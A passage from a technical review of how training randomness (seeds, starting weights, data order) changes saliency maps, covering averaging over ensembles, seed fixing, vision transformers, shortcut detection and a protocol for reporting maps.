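For tabular data, maps overlapped least when the starting weights varied, while for images the source of randomness made little difference. All four methods showed similar trends. For images, the overlap hardly changed when Apicella and colleagues included less accurate networks, so weaker networks were probably not the cause of the disagreement between maps.

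The study concludes that the starting weights are the most influential source of variation, but its image results give this little support. It also used only one value for each factor it held fixed. For example, all the networks that differed only in data order had the same starting weights, and another set might have given a different overlap.

A pool of 100 networks is large enough to estimate the share of runs that come close to the best accuracy. When Apicella and colleagues resampled their pools, the typical standard deviation of this share was 0.097 with 10 networks and 0.032 with 100. They did not run the same check for map overlap.

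Different maps don't prove that two networks work differently inside. In the X-ray example, the scanner's border and the technicians' letter always occur together in the original data, so those data can't be used to separate the two cues. This is a simple case of underspecification. Images from a third hospital, whose scanner leaves a border but whose technicians use no letter, could test whether the networks rely on different cues.

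### Summaries that hold across seeds

Some conclusions drawn from many maps are more stable than the maps themselves. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, from December 2025, introduces OSCAR, a method for detecting shortcuts, which are irrelevant cues that happen to accompany the label. In one experiment, networks had to recognise blond hair in 10,000 photographs of faces. Of these photographs, 99.5% showed either a blond woman or a man who wasn't blond, so a network could use signs of gender as a shortcut.

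The method has four steps:

1. Train one network on the biased photographs, one on a more balanced set, and one to recognise gender.
2. Make Grad-CAM maps of 1,000 test images with each network, divide every map into blocks, and rank the blocks by their average score.
3. Take the median rank of each block over all the images, which gives one profile per network.
4. Compute the correlation between the profiles of the biased network and the gender network, after removing what each shares with the balanced network's profile.

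For faces, this correlation was 0.96 with ResNet50 and 0.85 with InceptionV3, using blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. For chest X-rays with an artificial link between sex and fluid around the lungs, it was 0.91 and 0.79. As the training data included more counterexamples, the correlation fell below zero for faces and moved towards zero for X-rays.

The stability test used 100 seeds per architecture, and the correlation for faces remained highly stable. A result that occurs in only 3% of runs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. But all the networks started from ImageNet weights, and such a strong shortcut leaves little room for runs to differ, so the test cannot show that the correlation would be stable for networks trained from scratch or for weaker shortcuts. Stability also depended on the map method in two other architectures. Results were more stable with layer-wise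 relevance propagation for VGG16 and with Grad-CAM for MobileNetV3.

Taking the median over many images removes noise that varies between images, but not a preference that affects all of a network's maps. If half the pneumonia networks used the letter and half used the border, their profiles would differ however many X-rays the researchers included. The stable correlation suggests that the biased networks consistently ranked regions much as the gender networks did. It doesn't prove that the profiles were stable, because each run compares its own three networks, and their profiles could change together from run to run.

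The researchers also used the profiles to correct individual networks, by reducing the influence of regions linked to the shortcut and increasing the influence of regions linked to hair colour. In a ResNet50, this raised accuracy for the worst-served combination of gender and hair colour from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the regions were shifted at random, accuracy averaged 21.1%. This is good evidence that the original regions affected that network's predictions, a claim that one run is enough to support. For chest X-rays, the correction raised the lowest group accuracy of a ResNet50 only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and slightly lowered that of an InceptionV3.

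The ranking of map methods in *CASE* (2025) is another stable summary, as it held across five seeds. It is based on a test that compares two maps of an image from the same network, one for the most probable class and one for the runner-up. A method passes if the median overlap between their top 5% of pixels is significantly below 50%. If a pneumonia network's maps for "pneumonia" and "healthy" both highlighted the letter, they would not show which diagnosis the letter supports.

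All six methods passed in each of the five runs, which used DenseNet-201 on CIFAR-100. If the rankings were random, the chance that all five would match is about one in 270 billion, so five runs are enough to rule out coincidence. But they can't show that the ranking holds in nearly every run, or in other architectures.

The choice of layer had a larger effect than the seed. When the researchers took the maps from DenseNet's final normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer, four of the six methods failed. The test never compares one network's map with another's, so the stable ranking doesn't mean that the five networks highlighted the same pixels.

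### Vision transformers

The seed can also affect maps of vision transformers, which are not convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens exchange information from layer to layer, and the network makes its prediction from an additional class token. Researchers often make a map by applying the final classifier to each patch token as if it were the class token. They expect patches that show an elephant to have higher "elephant" scores than the background.

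Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli found in *The Explainability Illusion* (October 2026) that this is often false. They call a network aligned if the object scores higher than the background in at least two-thirds of images, inverted if it does so in less than a third, and unexplainable in between. The object scored higher in 98.4% of images for one standard classifier, but in only 2.0% for a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

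To study the causes, Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images with an object patch hidden in noise. They tested 147 configurations with three seeds each. In one configuration, which imitated CLIP's training, one seed produced an aligned network, another an inverted one and the third an unexplainable one. This shows that the seed can change the pattern, but three seeds are too few to estimate how often. With one aligned network out of three, the true share of aligned networks could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

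Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a simple transformer can have exactly the same logits for every image whether its patch-token maps are aligned or inverted, so its saliency and occlusion maps would be identical either way. Their experiments therefore don't measure how much saliency and occlusion maps vary in transformers, and they leave gradient-based methods to future work. Even an audit of a single network can fail if it uses patch-token maps, because an inverted map could give the hospital's letter a low score although the network relied on it completely.

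## Does averaging over many networks solve the problem?

To reduce the effect of differences between runs, Woerl and colleagues trained many networks with the same set-up, made a map of the same image with each, and averaged the maps pixel by pixel. The average keeps what the runs have in common, while their individual deviations partly cancel.

### How many networks it takes

If the runs are independent, averaging n maps divides the noise by √n and so multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by √n. Woerl and colleagues calculated a 5.5-fold gain from 30 networks and a 7-fold gain from 50, and expected this to raise the SNR of every method they tested well above 1. This is doubtful for SHAP maps of VGG19 on CIFAR-10, which had an SNR of 0.252. Multiplying by 5.5 gives 1.4, but part of the 0.252 is due to chance. Without that part, the SNR for an average of 30 networks is about 0.95.

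The cosine similarity c between two independent averages, each made from n networks, follows from the earlier conversion:

c = n·SNR² / (1 + n·SNR²), or n = c / ((1 − c)·SNR²)

With an SNR of 0.59 and a target similarity of 0.9, n is 9 / 0.348, or about 26. The table applies the formula to ResNet18 on Imagenette, using the ratios that Woerl and colleagues measured.

| Method | SNR of one map | Networks for a similarity of 0.8 | For 0.9 | For 0.95 |
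|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 27 | 61 | 128 |
| Plain gradient | 0.589 | 12 | 26 | 55 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 9 | 19 | 40 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Grad-CAM, top | 2.363 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each network in the table requires a complete training run, which is practical for small networks. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022), in *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, trained a reduced version of the Xception architecture in about an hour and a half on one 32-core processor, so 26 runs would take about a day and a half. The original Xception took three days to train on 60 GPUs, so 26 runs would take 78 days on the same hardware.

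To check an average over 30 networks without training a second set, one can split the networks into two halves of 15, average the maps within each half, and compare the two averages. If their similarity is r, the expected similarity between averages over two separate sets of 30 is 2r / (1 + r). For the plain gradients above, r should be about 0.84, which gives 0.91.

Averaging appears to require fewer networks when they all share the same starting weights. In Woerl and colleagues' comparison, fixing the starting weights raised the SNR from 0.694 to 0.830, which lowers the number of networks needed for a similarity of 0.9 from 19 to 14. But the average then includes whatever those starting weights contribute, and adding more runs does not remove it.

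### What the average map describes

Averaging gradients gives the same result as taking the gradient of an average. If S_i is the logit of a class in network i, then

(1/n) Σ ∇S_i(x) = ∇[(1/n) Σ S_i(x)]

The average saliency map equals the saliency map of an ensemble whose logit is the mean of its members' logits. Likewise, the average drop in probability when a window covers part of the image equals the drop in the average probability. An average map therefore explains an ensemble and does not necessarily describe any individual member.

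Averaging the maps is useful if people deploy the ensemble itself, but it doesn't help much with auditing a single network. If a hospital's pneumonia network relies on the letter in the corner of the image and the other 25 networks in the average don't, the letter appears in the averaged map at less than 4% of the strength it has in the map of the hospital's network.

The equality fails if one takes absolute values before averaging. Suppose a pixel has a derivative of +4 in half the networks and −4 in the other half. The derivative of the ensemble's logit is 0 at that pixel, but the average of the absolute values is 4. Adding more networks doesn't remove this error. Where the derivatives are pure noise, the average of their absolute values stays well above zero, so an unimportant area appears uniformly grey instead of black. Averaging Grad-CAM maps after setting their negative values to zero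 causes the same kind of error.

Dividing each map by its highest value before averaging gives more weight to networks with small gradients. These weights change from image to image, so the averages for different images don't describe a single ensemble. Taking absolute values or rescaling after averaging is harmless because it only affects the display.

### Mixtures and shared errors

The four-pixel networks show what can go wrong even with correct averaging. The table gives the derivatives for the same class A image as before, assuming that half the runs produce one network and half produce the other.

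| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | +4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second network | 0 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Average | +2 | −2 | −5 | +5 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The average suggests a network that responds to both rows, but neither network does for this image. The average is still stable, and more runs would only make it more precise.

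Here the standard deviation is as large as the average at every pixel, which suggests that the average may be misleading, but ordinary noise around a shared pattern could produce the same figures. Distinguishing noise from a mixture of different patterns requires looking at individual maps or checking whether the distances between networks form separate groups. Martins found no separate groups among her cartoon-face networks, so they may be uncommon, though a mixture can also arise without them if networks from different runs weight several features differently.

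Woerl and colleagues saw signs of such mixing when they generated images that maximise a class's logit. Images optimised for 20 ResNet18 networks together were often cleaner than those optimised for one, and seemed to show more complete features of the class. This would make sense if each network had learned only some of the features.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the runs share. If every network relies on the hospital's letter, the average map will highlight that letter strongly. Plain gradients can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off in every network, and averaging them won't recover it. Woerl and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy doesn't remove the influence of the architecture or the training settings. They considered averaging over architectures too, but could not say which ones to include.

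### Why small ensembles gained so little

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, tested averaging on two image datasets and five tabular datasets. For each image dataset, they trained 200 networks with different seeds and formed ensembles of 5 to 20. Before averaging, two networks' saliency maps of the same FashionMNIST image had a structural similarity of 0.25, while one network's maps of different images had a similarity of 0.50. Retraining changed the map more than changing the image did. For photographs of colorectal tissue, the similarity was 0.82 between networks and 0.18 between images, but those networks all started from the same pretrained weights.

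With all datasets combined, averaging roughly doubled agreement on the main measures. Black and colleagues describe the similarity as growing linearly with the number of networks. That can hold only while the similarity is low, since it cannot exceed 1, and the formula above predicts that each added network raises it by less.

These results seem to conflict with those of Watson and colleagues, whose ensembles of three DenseNets had almost the same consistency score as single networks. But three networks are very few, and averaging over three ResNet18s would raise the similarity of their gradients only from 0.26 to 0.51.

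The consistency score depends on whether a classifier can tell two sets of maps apart, which can remain easy even as the maps become more alike. In an invented example, one pixel has an average value of +1 in the first network's maps and −1 in the second's, with a standard deviation of 1 from image to image in both. A classifier that uses only the pixel's sign is right 84% of the time, which gives a consistency score of 0.32.

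If each network is replaced with an ensemble of nine, averaging typically shrinks both the fixed difference and the image-to-image noise to a third. The values are then +1/3 and −1/3, with a standard deviation of 1/3. The maps differ by a third as much at this pixel, but the classifier is still right 84% of the time and the score is still 0.32.

Watson and colleagues also trained their ensemble members on subsets of the images or trained them to make varied predictions, which could increase the variation that averaging has to remove.

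### Getting more from each network

In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to reach the same agreement with fewer runs. They trained 1,000 small fully connected networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights, and measured how often two ensembles agreed on the five most important features and their signs.

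Ordinary ensembles worked, but they needed many networks. On one credit dataset, the typical chance of a match rose from 50% for single networks to 95% for ensembles of 20. On another, ensembles of 12 raised it from about 0% to 40%.

Ley and colleagues then tried two additions:

- **Weight perturbation.** Add small random noise to the weights or biases of one layer, many times over, and average the results. This is similar to SmoothGrad, except that the noise goes into the network instead of the image.
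- **Mode connectivity.** Train a curved path between two networks' weights along which the loss stays low, and include networks from along the path in the ensemble.

With both additions, two trained networks reached the 40% that had previously required 12 networks. But for SHAP on a small German credit dataset, four networks with both additions reached 27%, the same as an ordinary ensemble of four. Adding too much noise to the weights can keep raising agreement while accuracy falls, so agreement alone is a poor guide to how much noise to add. All of these experiments used tabular data, and it is unclear how much convolutional networks would gain.

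Averaging the weights of separately trained networks is not a workable shortcut. The two four-pixel networks have filters (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). These average to (0, 0), so the resulting network gives every image a probability of 0.5.

Within a single run, though, averaging weights can work, because the weights at successive steps are close together. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) studied text classifiers and found that 40 to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds under ordinary training. They also trained networks while updating a running average of the weights after every batch, and restarted each epoch from that average. In a second version, they updated the average only after unusually large changes in the weights.

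Both versions made explanations, including gradient-based ones, more consistent across ten seeds. They also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy by 72% on average. On a set of medical notes about diabetes, the standard deviation fell from 2.26 to 0.25 points, but accuracy also fell, from 87.4% to 85.9%. The method needs almost no extra training, so it is worth testing on images. It produces one network per run, so the result still depends somewhat on the seed.

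### Fixing the seed

Of the options, fixing the seed and publishing it takes the least computation. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich did this for a small convolutional network trained on 2,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They fixed every random number generator, including those for augmentation and dropout, and switched on the software's deterministic mode. Repeated runs on one machine then gave the same weights and the same Grad-CAM maps.

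The same code gave different weights on a different machine. The accuracies were close, at 84.9% on a GPU and 83.6% on a CPU, but the GPU network classified a photograph of a chow as a dog with 88% probability, while the CPU network classified it as a cat with 76%. Their maps also differed. The reduced Xception also gave conflicting labels for a chow on two CPUs.

Fixing the seed makes a map repeatable and helps others check the code, but the map still comes from one arbitrary seed, and repeating it doesn't show that the highlighted features matter in other runs. Researchers can also try several seeds and report only the most convincing map. If one run in ten gives a map that looks convincing, someone who tries 20 seeds has an 88% chance of finding at least one.

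Researchers who resample the training data but keep the same seed can overestimate how well saliency results agree between training runs. In *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, the measurements selected by saliency overlapped more when the seed stayed the same and the training samples changed (0.13 to 0.30) than when only the seed changed (0.00 to 0.06).

### Abstaining when the networks disagree

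Black and colleagues' selective ensembles withhold a prediction when the members' votes are too close. For each image, the ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular classes and abstains unless a lead at least that large would have a probability of 5% or less if each vote were a coin toss between the two.

With five networks the ensemble always abstains, because even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. With ten, if only two classes receive votes, the split must be at least nine to one for the ensemble to give a label. In the tests, ensembles of ten never gave conflicting labels, and they abstained on 5.9% of the FashionMNIST images and 3.2% of the tissue images.

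This guarantee covers labels but not maps. Black and colleagues proved that two classifiers can give every input the same label and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. The proof, for two classes, starts with any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function. In each region where the original classifier gives one label, it adds a constant that makes the function's sign match that label. Adding a constant doesn't change the gradient, so the new classifier keeps that function's gradients except in a thin strip along the boundaries.

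Agreement between the maps therefore has to come from averaging them. Abstaining markedly changed the maps only where the ensembles abstained often, as on the German credit data.

### Changing the map or the training

When training many networks takes too much compute, Woerl and colleagues suggest using top-layer Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps varied least in their tests. They warn that the remaining variation could matter in critical applications. LIME maps can also be fairly stable if the runs share frozen pretrained features. In Re Depaolini and Hasson's experiments, the maps had an average correlation of about 0.85 across ten seeds.

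For questions about a whole dataset, another option that takes little compute is to summarise results over many images, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* does with its region correlations.

The recent paper *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* addresses a different kind of stability. It combines adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, with smoothing of the feature maps, so that saliency maps change less when the image changes slightly. A network whose maps are very stable in this sense could still highlight different features after retraining.

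### A protocol for reporting maps

A claim about one network needs only that network's map and a test of whether the highlighted region affects its output. For a claim about a set-up or its data, a report should include the following:

1. **Runs.** Give the number of networks, their accuracies and what varied between them. Apicella and colleagues point out that different sources of randomness call for different remedies, so "different seeds" is too vague. Mention any shared pretrained weights. A pilot of about ten runs can show how many are needed, using the formula for n after subtracting 1/10 from the squared SNR to correct for chance.
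2. **Mean.** Average the signed, unscaled maps, and take absolute values or rescale only for display. State whether the map shows logits or probabilities.
3. **Spread.** Print the standard deviation beside the mean on the same scale, with a few single-network maps. Report the similarity between the averages of two halves of the runs.
4. **Controls.** Compare the agreement with that between different networks' maps of different images. Repeat any method that uses random sampling on an unchanged network, and check that the maps change when the weights are random.
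5. **Examples.** Choose images and networks at random before looking at the maps. If an example is there to show an extreme case, label it as one and put a typical case beside it.
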